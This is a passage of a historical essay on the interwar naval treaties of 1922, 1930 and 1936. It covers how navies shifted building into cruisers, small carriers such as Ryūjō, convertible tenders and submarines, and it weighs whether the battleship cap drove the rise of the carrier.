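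How much effort navies shifted into cruisers depended on whether their governments would pay for them. Japan made the shift most deliberately. The historian Sadao Asada writes that its navy intended heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships. According to Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who taught history at the US Naval Academy, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction by 1927, and the United States had 155,000. In Britain, Stanley Baldwin's government announced new cruisers in October 1923, partly to create work in shipyards with high unemployment.

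Congress, however, believed that the Washington conference had made large naval budgets unnecessary. In December 1924 it authorised eight treaty cruisers but did not fund their construction. So in the United States, the cap on battleships at first reduced naval spending more than it shifted spending to other ships.

Most of the new cruisers were also thinly armoured, because designers could not fit 8-inch guns, high speed, long range and thick armour into 10,000 tons. The early American plans protected the machinery at the waterline and little else. Fanning reports that Britain's new 8-inch guns lost shell velocity after a few rounds, and that by 1926 Admiralty officials were considering a smaller gun and better protection.

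### Why the Geneva talks failed

The United States, Britain and Japan tried to cap cruisers at a conference in Geneva that ran from 20 June to 4 August 1927, according to the U.S. State Department's *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. France and Italy did not take part.

The Americans proposed a cap on each navy's total cruiser tonnage: 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and the British, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. Within its total, each navy could choose its own mix of ships. The British wanted to apply the 5 : 5 : 3 ratio only to cruisers with 8-inch guns, then limit all later cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. They did not want a cap on the total tonnage of the smaller type. They said the empire's trade routes required seventy cruisers, fifteen heavy and fifty-five light. The Americans were dismayed to learn that this came to about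 608,000 tons, twice the highest figure they had proposed.

On 5 July the Americans announced that they would not consider a cruiser total above 400,000 tons. If Britain had built fifteen cruisers of 10,000 tons within that total, its other fifty-five would have had to average about 4,500 tons. The Americans wanted up to twenty-five heavy cruisers, which would have fitted easily within the same total. A cap on total tonnage therefore suited the Americans, who wanted fewer, larger ships, while a limit on the size of each ship suited the British, who wanted many small ones. Each side could call its plan fair because both plans treated the navies equally on paper.

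The proposal to limit new cruisers to 6-inch guns would have a similar hidden advantage for Britain. Britain owned several dozen large merchant ships that could mount 6-inch guns in wartime, and Article XIV of the Washington treaty allowed owners to strengthen the decks for these guns in peacetime. Merchant ships could not carry 8-inch guns, so the limit would make Britain's merchant fleet a useful reserve of auxiliary cruisers. The American press quickly called the proposal a trick.

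The governments also disagreed about equality in cruisers. William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Americans that they could have as many cruisers as Britain. Winston Churchill, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who had tried to cut cruiser building, argued in Cabinet that the United States wanted equality for prestige and would build slowly if Britain did. The Cabinet then instructed its delegates not to concede equality in light cruisers, reversing what Bridgeman had said.

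Japan said the British figures were too high and suggested a combined limit on cruisers and destroyers of 450,000 tons for each of the larger navies and 300,000 tons for itself. Naval Gazing (2019) explains that Japan cared less about the details of the restrictions than about improving on the 60 per cent ratio it had received at Washington. The subject was already so sensitive that one Japanese delegate joked about fining anyone who used the word "ratio" five francs.

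Fanning blames the political leaders for letting the admirals run the Geneva negotiations. At Washington, Hughes had overruled his naval advisers. At Geneva, Rear Admiral Frank Schofield helped talk the American delegation out of a compromise on the number of heavy cruisers, and said that the country could break up the conference without serious harm. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* finds that the governments also concluded that technical specialists could not reach an agreement and should only advise.

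American shipbuilders also stood to gain if the Geneva talks failed. They calculated that restrictions on cruisers might cost them up to $54 million, and paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to go there and brief journalists against the British. Fanning thinks Shearer made little difference. But his presence shows that five years of building outside the cap had given companies a reason to oppose extending it.

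The delegates did settle some smaller matters. They agreed on a maximum of 1,500 tons for an ordinary destroyer and 1,850 for a flotilla leader, a larger destroyer that carried extra equipment. Leaders could make up to 16 per cent of each navy's destroyer tonnage. Vessels of less than 600 tons would be exempt. All these figures reappeared in the treaty of 1930.

### *Ryūjō*, the carrier that was too small to count

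In its opening proposals at Geneva, Japan asked the other powers to exempt carriers of less than 10,000 tons. It had a practical interest in this because its 1927 building programme included one.

*Ryūjō* was a carrier of about 8,000 tons. The Washington treaty did not count carriers that small, so it would add aircraft to the fleet without using any of the 27,200 tons left in Japan's carrier allowance.

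Mitsubishi laid the keel of the carrier *Ryūjō* at Yokohama on 26 November 1929. The plans showed a low ship with a single hangar, 24 aircraft and almost no armour. On 22 April 1930, Japan signed the London treaty, which redefined an aircraft carrier as any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". *Ryūjō* therefore lost its exemption before it was launched. Once it counted towards Japan's carrier allowance, about 19,200 tons were left. The 7,500-ton *Hōshō*, Japan's first carrier, now counted too, unless Japan replaced it.

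Between laying Ryujo's keel and launching the ship on 2 April 1931, the Japanese navy doubled the planned air group from 24 aircraft to 48 and added a second hangar above the first. It did so because it had decided that 24 aircraft were too few to be effective, according to History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)*. The London treaty probably strengthened the case, since the navy had more reason to make a ship effective if it used up part of a fixed tonnage total, but the weakness of the original air group would have been reason enough.

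The navy did not enlarge the hull to match. With the second hangar, the sides of the ship rose almost 15 metres above the water instead of 4.6, on a hull only 20 metres wide. *Ryūjō* entered service on 9 May 1933, top-heavy and barely stable in rough seas. It could operate only 37 of its 48 aircraft at once.

On 12 March 1934 a new Japanese torpedo boat, *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm. Its design was also a product of the treaties. Japan had kept the class below 600 tons because the London treaty exempted surface warships up to that size, but had then given the ships too many weapons. The accident led the navy to check the stability of its whole fleet. That May it sent *Ryūjō* back to the dockyard, strengthened the keel and added ballast and bulges. In September 1935 a typhoon damaged *Ryūjō*'s bridge and flight deck and flooded its hangar, and another refit lasted until the end of May 1936.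 By then the ship had spent more than ten of its first thirty-seven months in dockyards.

Navypedia puts *Ryūjō*'s true displacement near 10,000 tons when Japan was declaring 8,000, and the weight of its ballast at 1,200 tons. After its second refit, the ship displaced about 10,400 tons, more than the limit it was designed to stay under.

When new, *Ryūjō* could operate 3.7 aircraft for every 1,000 tons of its true weight. The American *Ranger*, which the US Navy soon judged too small, had room for 5.2. The comparison is rough because the two navies counted aircraft differently, but it suggests that Japan gave up a good deal of aircraft capacity to use the exemption. By 1941 one of *Ryūjō*'s two lifts was too small for most front-line aircraft, which slowed their movement between hangar and deck. Japan built no other carrier of this kind.

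### Cruisers with flight decks

The London treaty ended the exemption for small carriers but created another. Under Article 3, a navy could fit a flight deck to a cruiser without counting the ship as a carrier, so long as it had not designed the ship exclusively for aircraft. Article 16 let each of the three largest navies do this with up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage, but the treaty (reproduced by NavWeaps) forbade them to add landing decks to existing battleships.

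A quarter of the United States' cruiser total was 80,875 tons, enough for eight ships of 10,000 tons. An American design of 1930 combined a light cruiser with a carrier. It had nine 6-inch guns forward, and a hangar for 24 aircraft and a 350-foot flight deck aft. Eight of these ships could have carried 192 aircraft, somewhat more than *Lexington* and *Saratoga* carried together, without using any of the carrier allowance.

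The Navy kept redesigning the ship for ten years. A 1934 version had twelve guns, placed at both ends, and a flight deck of only 200 feet between them. A December 1939 version had grown to 12,000 tons. Congress never paid for one. The Naval War College studied the idea and concluded that even 12,000 tons was too small for a ship that had to do both jobs, and the Navy shelved the plans in 1940.

The unused quarter shows that a legal exemption is of little use if the engineering does not work. On a hybrid cruiser, the flight deck took up space and weight needed for guns, while the guns took up length that aircraft needed for landing. The United States also had no pressing need for the hybrid, because in the early 1930s tens of thousands of tons of its ordinary carrier allowance were still unused.

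### Tenders and liners that could become carriers

Japan found a better route in support vessels, such as oil tankers and tenders, which supply and repair other ships. The Washington treaty did not count them. The London treaty continued the exemption for support vessels that had no armour, torpedoes or equipment for landing aircraft, carried no more than four guns of over 3 inches, and could not exceed 20 knots.

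These conditions applied to a ship as built and did not cover later changes to the hull. In April 1933 Japan laid down *Taigei*, a submarine tender with a hull long enough for a flight deck. It laid down two similar ships, *Tsurugizaki* in December 1934 and *Takasaki* in June 1935, and designed them to serve as tankers, tenders or carriers as needed. These two became the carriers *Shōhō* and *Zuihō*.

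Passenger liners offered a similar reserve. The Washington treaty prohibited peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, apart from strengthening their decks, but it did not limit the size, speed or number of these ships. In March 1939 a Japanese yard began building the liner *Kashiwara Maru*. The navy paid part of the cost in return for features that would make conversion to a carrier easier, then bought the ship in 1941 and completed it as *Jun'yō*. The tonnages in the table are standard displacements after conversion, rounded to the nearest hundred.

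| Carrier | Begun as | Keel laid | In service as a carrier | Tons | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zuihō* | Tender *Takasaki* | June 1935 | December 1940 | 11,300 | about 30 |
| *Shōhō* | Tender *Tsurugizaki* | December 1934 | Winter of 1941–42 | 11,300 | about 30 |
| *Jun'yō* | Liner *Kashiwara Maru* | March 1939 | May 1942 | 23,800 | about 50 |
| *Ryūhō* | Tender *Taigei* | April 1933 | November 1942 | 16,400 | 31 to 36 |

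Together the four came to 62,800 tons, more than three-quarters of the 81,000 tons of carriers that the Washington treaty had allowed Japan. None of them broke the treaty, because Japan converted them all after it had expired. Only the three tenders were a response to the treaty's limit on carrier tonnage, since Japan began them while it still applied. *Jun'yō* came after the limit had ended. By 1939 Japan could build any carrier it could afford, and a liner was attractive because a shipping company would share the cost.

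Conversion could take many months. The tender *Taigei* entered the yard in December 1941 and emerged as the carrier *Ryūhō* almost a year later, with new engines. Still, starting with a finished hull saved a navy the years needed to build one, and foreign observers could see only a tender until the work began.

### The caps of 1930

The London conference agreed limits on cruisers, which the Geneva conference had failed to do. The table gives the totals in Article 16 of the resulting treaty, which the three navies could not exceed on 31 December 1936. The last column is calculated by division. The treaty also capped submarines.

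| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 tons, 18 ships | 146,800 tons, 15 ships | 108,400 tons, 12 ships | 60% |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons | 70% |

Britain accepted 339,000 tons of cruisers, little more than half of what it had called essential at Geneva three years earlier. Its strategic position had not changed that much. The earlier figure had been partly a bargaining position, and a new Labour government was more willing to overrule the Admiralty.

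The negotiators settled the old dispute over large and small cruisers by setting an exchange rate between them. The United States received more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones. Under Article 18, the United States could give up any of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. If it gave up all three, its cruiser total would be 338,998 tons, two tons short of the British figure. One ton of heavy cruiser was thus worth about one and a half tons of light cruiser. The rate was set to make the totals equal and had no basis in gunnery or tactics, but it allowed two navies with different needs to agree that they were equal.

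Article 18 also softened the ratio for Japan. The United States would have only fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935 and would complete the last three one at a time from 1936 to 1938. Japan's twelve would amount to 72 per cent of the tonnage of those fifteen. Japan would therefore have the 70 per cent it wanted for the few years the treaty would last, even though the treaty set the 60 per cent ratio the Americans wanted.

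France and Italy did not accept the new totals. Britain had to worry about their shipbuilding as well as that of its treaty partners, so Article 21 included what became known as the escalator clause. If one of the three powers believed that new construction by an outsider materially affected its security, it could notify the others and exceed its total. The others could then raise their totals in proportion. The clause kept the treaty tolerable for a member facing an outsider's buildup, but it let each member decide whether its own security was affected.

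The caps slowed Japan. Hoffman finds that its naval building programmes fell in 1930 and 1931 to their lowest level since the First World War. He credits a liberal government that complied with the treaty and cut spending during the Depression, but it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the treaty and how much from the cuts. The United States was further below its limits than Japan. From 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, and President Hoover requested no new ships.

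Japan also looked for advantages within the new categories. It used part of its light-cruiser tonnage for four ships of the *Mogami* class, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest caliber the category allowed. After the treaties lapsed, it replaced the guns on each ship with ten 8-inch ones. According to Hoffman, Japan also cheated by understating the displacement of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons each. This gave it stronger ships but no more of them, and he sees no sign that the extra weight decided any battle.

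### Limits on size in 1936

The second London treaty, signed in 1936, dropped the limits on each navy's total tonnage because new ones would have required agreement on a ratio, and Japan had just left the conference over that question. The treaty instead limited the individual ships and required advance notice of construction. Its text shows how much the negotiators had learned about how navies got around the earlier agreements.

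| Route | Washington, 1922 | London, 1930 | London, 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cruisers | Up to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, any number | Totals for three navies | No more with guns above 6.1 inches, and none above 8,000 tons |
| Small carriers | Exempt up to 10,000 tons | Counted at any size | Counted as carriers at any size, but no total |
| Cruisers with flight decks | No specific rule | Up to a quarter of cruiser tonnage | Allowed if aircraft are not the main purpose |
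| Support ships | Exempt | Exempt if slow and lightly armed | Exempt, with notice before conversion |

The signatories agreed to lay down no treaty cruisers before 1943, to build no cruiser larger than 8,000 tons, and to build no battleship smaller than 17,500 tons. These limits banned gun-armed warships between the two sizes, so that no navy could start a new race with ships slightly bigger than a cruiser.

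The new treaty's definition of a carrier was harder to evade. The treaties of 1922 and 1930 had covered ships designed for the "exclusive" purpose of carrying aircraft, while the new one covered ships "designed or adapted primarily" for it, which included conversions and ships with a secondary role. Members had to give four months' notice before altering a finished ship in a way that changed its category. Every year they also had to update a list of their support vessels with their speeds, engines and guns. Before laying a keel, they had to report fifteen particulars, including the ship's horsepower, fuel type and approximate number of aircraft. The Washington treaty had required little more than displacement and dimensions.

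By 1936 the powers had good definitions and good reporting rules. These would have exposed Japan's tenders when it converted them, but they did not apply to Japan, which had made the most inventive use of the old exemptions. The rules also bound the members only loosely. If an outsider built or ordered an oversized battleship, carrier or submarine, each member could exceed the limits after three months of consultation. If another country's cruiser building threatened a member's security, that member could resume building treaty cruisers as soon as it had notified the others.

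### Why Japan left

Under Article XXIII, the Washington treaty would have stayed in force past 1936 if Japan had not given notice in December 1934 that it was ending it. At the second London conference, Japan demanded naval equality with the United States and Britain. Both refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out. Americans took the news calmly, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history. The Washington Post saw no cause for excitement, and the Los Angeles Times looked forward to a naval race, which leaders in Washington and London expected to win.

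Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the beginning. According to Costlow, Katō Kanji, a senior naval officer, wept on the day Japan accepted 60 per cent and shouted that war with America had started. The navy split into factions for and against the treaties. After the London treaty extended the 60 per cent ratio to heavy cruisers, an assassin shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had accepted it. Fanning thinks his death helped bring down the last liberal cabinet in Japan before 1945.

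But Japan had accepted the same ratio when it signed in 1922. Katō Tomosaburō, then navy minister, agreed to it because he thought Japan could not win a building race with the United States. He told colleagues that the treaty would limit a much richer rival. Resentment of the ratio can explain why so many officers wanted to leave the treaty, but not why they got their way in 1934.

Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, point to politics. The Depression turned Americans inward. Japanese naval leaders saw that the United States was not building even the ships it was allowed, and concluded that American wealth would matter little without the will to use it. Katō had thought the treaty a good bargain because it limited American shipbuilding, but by the 1930s Congress was doing that without a treaty.

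Costlow and the Maurers use this history to argue for stronger American nuclear forces, while Hoffman used it in 1991 to argue for a naval agreement with the Soviet Union. They disagree about whether the treaties caused American restraint. Costlow says Congress put off building ships because it expected the next treaty to restrict them. Hoffman says Congress was already cutting the fleet before the Washington conference met, and the dates support him. But they agree that the first treaty shifted the competition to cruisers and that American building lagged far behind what the treaties permitted.

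Japan's ship designs also count against the ratio as the main cause. In 1934, the year it gave notice, Japan began to design the *Yamato* class, battleships of 72,000 tons. The 35,000-ton limit on each ship would have ruled them out even if Japan had been granted an equal ratio. At least part of the navy wanted ships that no likely treaty would allow.

Navies' shift to exempt ships does not explain when the treaty system broke down either. Most of the shift happened between 1922 and 1930, when navies could build as many cruisers as they liked, and the system survived those years. The shift badly strained relations between Britain and the United States for a while, but the two countries then agreed to limit cruisers in a treaty that Japan also signed. Japan left the system after the exemptions had narrowed.

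Narrowing the exemptions may have made Japan more likely to leave the treaty system. In the 1920s, Japanese admirals who disliked the 60 per cent limit on battleships could compensate with cruisers, destroyers and a small carrier that did not count toward the limits. The London treaty capped all of these. Japan received better ratios for some of them than it had for battleships, but it could no longer improve its position much by building other types of ship, so officers who wanted a stronger fleet had to oppose the treaties themselves.

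## Why were submarines left out, and how much fighting power moved to them?

The Washington conference left submarines uncapped because Britain wanted to ban them, while France insisted on a right to 90,000 tons. Britain then refused to limit the smaller ships it would need to hunt submarines, which is partly why cruisers also escaped a cap. Submarines did enormous damage in the Second World War, especially to merchant shipping. But navies built most of those submarines after the treaty limits had lapsed, and Germany, which built the most, never signed the Washington treaty.

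### The quarrel of 1921–22

Hughes's opening plan allowed the United States and Britain 90,000 tons of submarines each and Japan 54,000. American officers wanted a strong submarine force because they expected to fight Japan. According to Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, they argued that submarines could delay an attack on America's Pacific islands until the main fleet arrived. Captain Sinclair Cannon added that the mere existence of submarines might keep Britain from going to war. Three years earlier, at the Paris peace conference, the United States had favoured abolishing submarines.

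British experts first asked for submarine limits at half the American figures. On 22 December 1921 Lord Lee, the head of the Admiralty, went further and offered to scrap Britain's whole submarine fleet if the other powers scrapped theirs. He argued that submarines were mainly useful for sinking merchant ships, on which Britain depended. He also complained that Hughes's plan would let submarine fleets grow at a conference meant to shrink navies. He was right about Japan, whose proposed limit of 54,000 tons was two-thirds more than it had built or begun.

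The table shows how far apart the five powers were. The existing tonnages and the American offers come from Hansard's *Great Powers Submarine Tonnage*, a parliamentary answer of February 1922. The figures are only roughly comparable because at the conference the British measured a submarine's displacement on the surface, while the Americans measured its larger displacement under water.

| Power | Built and building | First American offer | Second American offer | What the power wanted |
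|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 94,600 | 90,000 | 60,000 | 90,000, later 60,000 |
| Britain | 80,476 | 90,000 | 60,000 | Abolition, or a low limit |
| Japan | 32,219 | 54,000 | 31,452 | 54,000 |
| France | 30,873 | 31,500 | 31,391 | 90,000 |
| Italy | 20,257 | 31,500 | 21,000 | The same as France |

Albert Sarraut, speaking for France, called the submarine a defensive weapon for countries without many battleships. He said France needed submarines all the more because of the sacrifices it was making in capital ships. So at least one government openly used the battleship cap as a reason to want more submarines. This argument may have been partly a bargaining tactic. Douglas thinks France gave way on battleships to strengthen its later claim to smaller ships.

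Balfour asked why 175,000 tons of French battleships needed 90,000 tons of submarines to scout for them, and concluded that France meant to attack merchant shipping. Lee then quoted an article in which Captain Castex, a French naval officer, defended Germany's submarine campaign and said that the weapon to overthrow British naval power had arrived. The French admiral at the conference called the article a monstrosity and disowned it.

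The U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* notes that Italy, Japan and, to some extent, the United States opposed abolishing submarines, as France did. France usually gets the blame for the failure, but its consent alone would not have been enough for an agreement, because Japan also objected to Hughes's second offer, which would have frozen Japan's submarine fleet at about 31,000 tons.

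The disagreement spread to other ships. Winston Churchill, then Colonial Secretary, had told Balfour in a secret message that if submarines were still allowed, Britain must insist "at all costs" on freedom to build any ship below about 10,000 tons. When France confirmed its demand on 28 December, Balfour refused any limit on vessels that could fight submarines, a category that included nearly every ship smaller than a battleship.

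The delegates did agree on rules for using submarines. Elihu Root, a former American Secretary of State, drafted a separate treaty that banned submarine attacks on merchant shipping and said violators could be punished as pirates. France never ratified it, so it never took effect. Admiral Pratt, who later commanded the attacking side in the Panama exercise, compared the treaty to Prohibition and wrote that it was "made to be broken".

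### The limits of the 1930s

At the 1930 London conference, the United States joined Britain in asking for submarines to be abolished, and France and Japan again refused. The treaty limited the United States, Britain and Japan to 52,700 tons of submarines each. Submarines were the only category in which Japan won equality, though it had asked for about 78,000 tons, roughly what it already had. To soften the cut, Article 20 let Japan start building up to 19,200 tons of replacements early.

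The treaty, as NavWeaps reproduces it, limited most submarines to 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns. Each country could have three larger boats of up to 2,800 tons, and France could keep a 2,880-ton boat with 8-inch guns that it had already launched. A navy could fit 26 boats of 2,000 tons into its allowance, or 35 of 1,500 tons, so the cap on total tonnage gave navies a reason to keep each boat small.

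France and Italy did not accept the total. French law provided for 99,000 tons of ocean-going submarines and 30,000 tons of coastal ones, according to a 1932 press report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Italy began 22 submarines in 1931.

Article 22 of the 1930 treaty revived the idea of rules for attacks on merchant ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather with land or another vessel close by. To obey these rules, a submarine would often have had to surface next to a ship that might be armed or radio for help, and it had no room for another crew. The rules had no expiry date. The powers restated them in a protocol in November 1936, and Germany joined it that month.

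The second London treaty, signed earlier in 1936, kept the 2,000-ton limit on each submarine but dropped the limit on total tonnage, as it did for other warships.

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having submarines, but German naval officers kept up their expertise by paying for design work abroad. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build a fleet of up to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage. Submarines had a separate ratio of 45 per cent, or about 23,700 tons, since Britain's own submarine limit was then 52,700 tons. Germany could raise that ratio to 100 per cent if it decided that circumstances required it and told Britain.

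Germany announced in December 1938 that it would build up to 100 per cent of Britain's submarine tonnage. In February 1939 a British admiral in Parliament was still asking for the reasons (Hansard, 1939). Two months later Hitler renounced the naval agreement between the two countries. That agreement had replaced a total ban on German submarines with a generous allowance, so Germany returned to submarines because a limit on them was loosened, not because a new limit was placed on its battleships.

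### Japan's plan to wear down the American fleet

Japan had the strongest military reason to link submarines to the battleship ratio. Its navy expected an American battle fleet to cross the Pacific and planned to weaken it on the way, before a single decisive battle near Japan. *Operating Below Crush Depth* (Grogan, 2011) credits the submarine part of the plan to Nobumasa Suetsugu, a gunnery officer who took command of Japan's main submarine squadron in 1923 with no practical experience of submarines. Suetsugu wanted to destroy 30 per cent of the enemy's strength before the battle.

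Suppose the American fleet has a strength of 100 and Japan, at the Washington ratio, has 60. If the Americans lose 30 on the way and Japan loses nothing, Japan's odds improve to 60 against 70. The same losses would have made the fleets equal at the 70 per cent ratio Japan had wanted, whereas at 60 per cent Japan would have had to destroy 40 per cent of the American fleet to make them equal.

In one version of Japan's plan, thirty submarines would form three north-south lines across the American fleet's route. When the fleet reached a line, the ten submarines in it would close in, attack and then follow. Other submarines would watch American harbours and report when the fleet sailed. The plan required big, fast submarines, and by 1941 Japan had some that could travel 14,000 miles and reach more than 23 knots on the surface. Some carried a small scouting aircraft. The submarines' torpedoes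 ran on oxygen and left almost no visible wake.

Even these boats were too slow for the plan. Grogan calculates that a submarine spending ten hours a day under water at 5 knots, and the rest on the surface at full speed, would cover 379 miles a day, an average of 15.8 knots. A faster fleet would leave it behind even if the submarine never stopped to attack. In exercises from 1938 to 1940, submarines performed badly against warships, struggled to keep watch on harbours, and could not get ahead of a fleet again after attacking it.

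In an exercise around Japan in October 1940, submarine crews counted 133 merchant ships as sunk, which suggested that submarines would be better used against merchant ships than warships. But the submarine commanders paid more attention to the danger that an enemy could locate the boats by their radio signals, and the navy kept warships as its main target.

Bailey, in *Military Strategy*, dates Japan's strategy of "interception and attrition" to 1907, fifteen years before the treaty set the ratio, so the treaty did not create it. Japan would probably have needed the strategy even more without a treaty, since the United States could afford to outbuild Japan by a wider margin than 5 to 3. But the cap did make the task easier to define, because Japanese planners knew how many battleships they had to make up for.

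### Did the cap push navies towards submarines?

If the battleship cap led navies to build more submarines, the countries that gave up the most battleships should have built the most submarines. The table counts completed boats. The 1921 figures are from Hansard (1921). For 1939, the Japanese and Italian figures are from the League of Nations' *Armaments Year-Book* (1940), and the German figure is from an American naval attaché's report in Warshipsresearch's *The German submarine strength according to a report of the American Naval* (2026). The American figure, from Ahoy - Mac's Web Log, is for December 1941, when the country entered the war.

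| Navy | 1921 | Early 1930 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 107 | 122 | 111 (1941) |
| Britain and Commonwealth | 92 | 53 | about 60 |
| France | 49 | 52 | about 80 |
| Italy | 51 | 53 | 105 |
| Japan | 24 | 64 | 59 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 | 57 |

The United States and Britain scrapped far more battleship tonnage than anyone else, but the American submarine fleet hardly grew and the British one shrank by more than a third. By June 1935 Britain had 52,194 tons of submarines under 13 years old, built or under construction, according to Hansard (1935). France had 78,869 tons and Japan 76,474.

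France and Italy expanded their submarine fleets while they still had permission to build battleships, so the cap was not what held back their battleships in the 1920s. Both could have started new battleships in 1927 and 1929, but neither did, and the 1930 treaty preserved their right to build them. The Soviet Union, which had not signed the Washington treaty, ordered 20 submarines in 1934. Italy ordered ten that year, the United States six, Japan four, Britain three and France two, according to Preston and Batchelor's *The Submarine Since 1919*. Submarines were a cheap way for a weaker navy to threaten a stronger one, whether or not battleships were capped.

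Japan fits the theory better. Its submarine fleet grew from 32,219 tons built or under construction in 1922 to 76,863 tons in service in 1939, with another 28,000 tons under construction. The number of boats fell slightly after 1930, but the newer ones were larger. Even so, more than two-thirds of the 1922 tonnage was already under construction when the treaty was signed, so the expansion had begun under the old battleship programme.

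The lack of a submarine cap probably mattered more than the battleship cap. Hughes's first offer would have limited Japan to 54,000 tons of submarines and France to 31,500, and both countries far exceeded those limits.

### What submarines did in the war

Grogan judges that Japan's submarines had little effect on the war, despite good boats and highly trained crews. They sank the American carrier *Wasp* and the already damaged *Yorktown* in 1942, but they never wore down a battle fleet as Suetsugu had planned.

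American submarines did far more damage by attacking merchant ships. They sank over half of all the Japanese vessels destroyed in the war, according to *World War II Pacific naval campaigns*, an online history. The US government's post-war bombing survey credited them with about 55 per cent of the 8.9 million tons of merchant shipping that Japan lost. Japan had to import oil, ore and food by sea, so the losses left its industry short of fuel and raw materials and its people short of food.

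The 111 American submarines of December 1941 included some old boats from the First World War era and long-range boats built in the 1930s. American yards completed about 200 more during the war, most of them in the *Gato* class and its successors, which the Navy began laying down in 1940, after all tonnage limits had ended. Sinkings peaked in 1944, when the wartime boats made up much of the force. The Navy drew its designs and many of its experienced crews from the boats of the 1930s, but those boats could not have done the same damage by themselves.

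The submarine campaign also succeeded for several reasons that had nothing to do with the battleship cap. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, setting aside the rules it had accepted in 1930. CIMSEC's *Re-Envisioned Pacific*, an analysis of Japan's strategic options, adds that the Americans could read Japanese merchant shipping messages and that Japan was slow to organise convoys and anti-submarine defences.

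Germany's campaign depended even more on wartime construction. Of its 57 boats in September 1939, 32 were small 250-ton craft that the American attaché thought unsuitable for long cruises. Germany built more than a thousand others during the war. The Allies sank hundreds, but the Naval Historical Society of Australia counts 379 remaining at the end, including boats that surrendered, escaped to Argentina or were scuttled by their crews. About 30,000 Allied merchant seamen died. Germany had also waged a devastating submarine campaign in the First World War, before any treaty limited battleships.

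The Washington treaty's clearest contribution to the American campaign was probably its freeze on bases in the western Pacific, which gave the Navy another reason to build submarines that could cross the ocean and stay there for weeks. The Navy wanted that range so the submarines could scout for the battle fleet and attack enemy warships, but from 1941 it used them to hunt freighters and tankers off Japan.

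## Did the battleship cap cause the rise of the carrier?

The cap on battleships probably gave the American and Japanese fleets large carriers several years early, but it was not the main reason that carriers displaced battleships. Aircraft improved greatly between the wars, and the navies that used them best were rivals in the Pacific and kept control of their own pilots. Once the limits ended, all five treaty navies laid down new battleships.

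The two main explanations for the carrier's rise are that the treaty freed hulls, money and attention that would otherwise have gone to more battleships, and that aircraft would have overtaken the big gun regardless of the treaty. Both can be partly true, and they differ mostly over what would have happened without a treaty. The best evidence on that question comes from comparing the five navies, looking at what they built after the treaty expired, and tracing how aircraft changed.

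### The argument that the treaty helped

Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a widely read history of the US Navy in the Second World War, thought the treaties did nothing but harm. John Kuehn, a military historian, set out to refute him in a book about the Navy's General Board. In the U.S. Naval Institute's 2009 interview *Agents of Innovation*, Kuehn says the treaty pushed the Navy to plan a fleet that could fight its way across the Pacific with little help from land bases.

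His argument depends less on the battleship cap than on Article XIX, which froze American bases in the western Pacific. A fleet without bases had to bring its own air power, repair docks and supplies. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the treaties, Admiral Edward Eberle, the head of the Navy, recommended in 1925 making up for the missing bases with modernised battleships, longer-range submarines, 10,000-ton cruisers and more emphasis on carrier aviation.

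In *Agents of Innovation*, a review of Kuehn's book, Pearlman (2010) thinks Kuehn proves "hands down" that the treaty made the US Navy stronger by 1941. Kuehn's evidence on carriers is weaker. His three case studies are the modernisation of old battleships, the floating dry docks, and the cruiser with a flight deck, which the Navy never built. In an interview with Nelson about a later book, Kuehn said his coverage of innovation had been "episodic, not comprehensive".

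Even without the treaty, the United States might have lacked strong Pacific bases. The base freeze in Article XIX lapsed at the end of 1936, yet in February 1939 the House of Representatives refused to spend $5 million on the harbour at Guam. And if the freeze did matter most, the cause was the wider bargain and not the battleship cap alone. Japan accepted its lower battleship ratio in return for the freeze, but another treaty could have capped battleships without restricting bases.

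Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, suggests that if the United States and Britain had kept competing to build battleships, they might have spent less on carriers and their aircraft. Van Tol, an American naval officer, drew on a comparison of the two navies by the historians Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles. He is sure that without the treaty, *Lexington* and *Saratoga* would have been battlecruisers.

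### The fleet the United States gave up

In 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers. When the Washington conference opened, the Navy had finished only *Maryland*. The other fifteen were three sister ships of *Maryland*, six 43,200-ton battleships with twelve 16-inch guns each, and the six *Lexington*-class battlecruisers. These fifteen would have totalled about 618,000 tons.

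With those fifteen added to the eighteen capital ships that the treaty let it keep in 1922, the United States would have had 33 capital ships, including 27 battleships and six battlecruisers. The fleet would have totaled about 1.1 million tons, more than twice the eventual allowance of 525,000. The battlecruisers, at about 33 knots, would have been far faster than any American battleship, so they could have done much of the scouting and raiding that the Navy later tried out with its two big carriers.

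This is an upper limit, because Congress was already cutting the fleet before the conference met and might have cancelled or delayed the ships furthest from completion. Completing even half of the ships would have cost a great deal, and the Navy would then have had to crew and fuel them every year.

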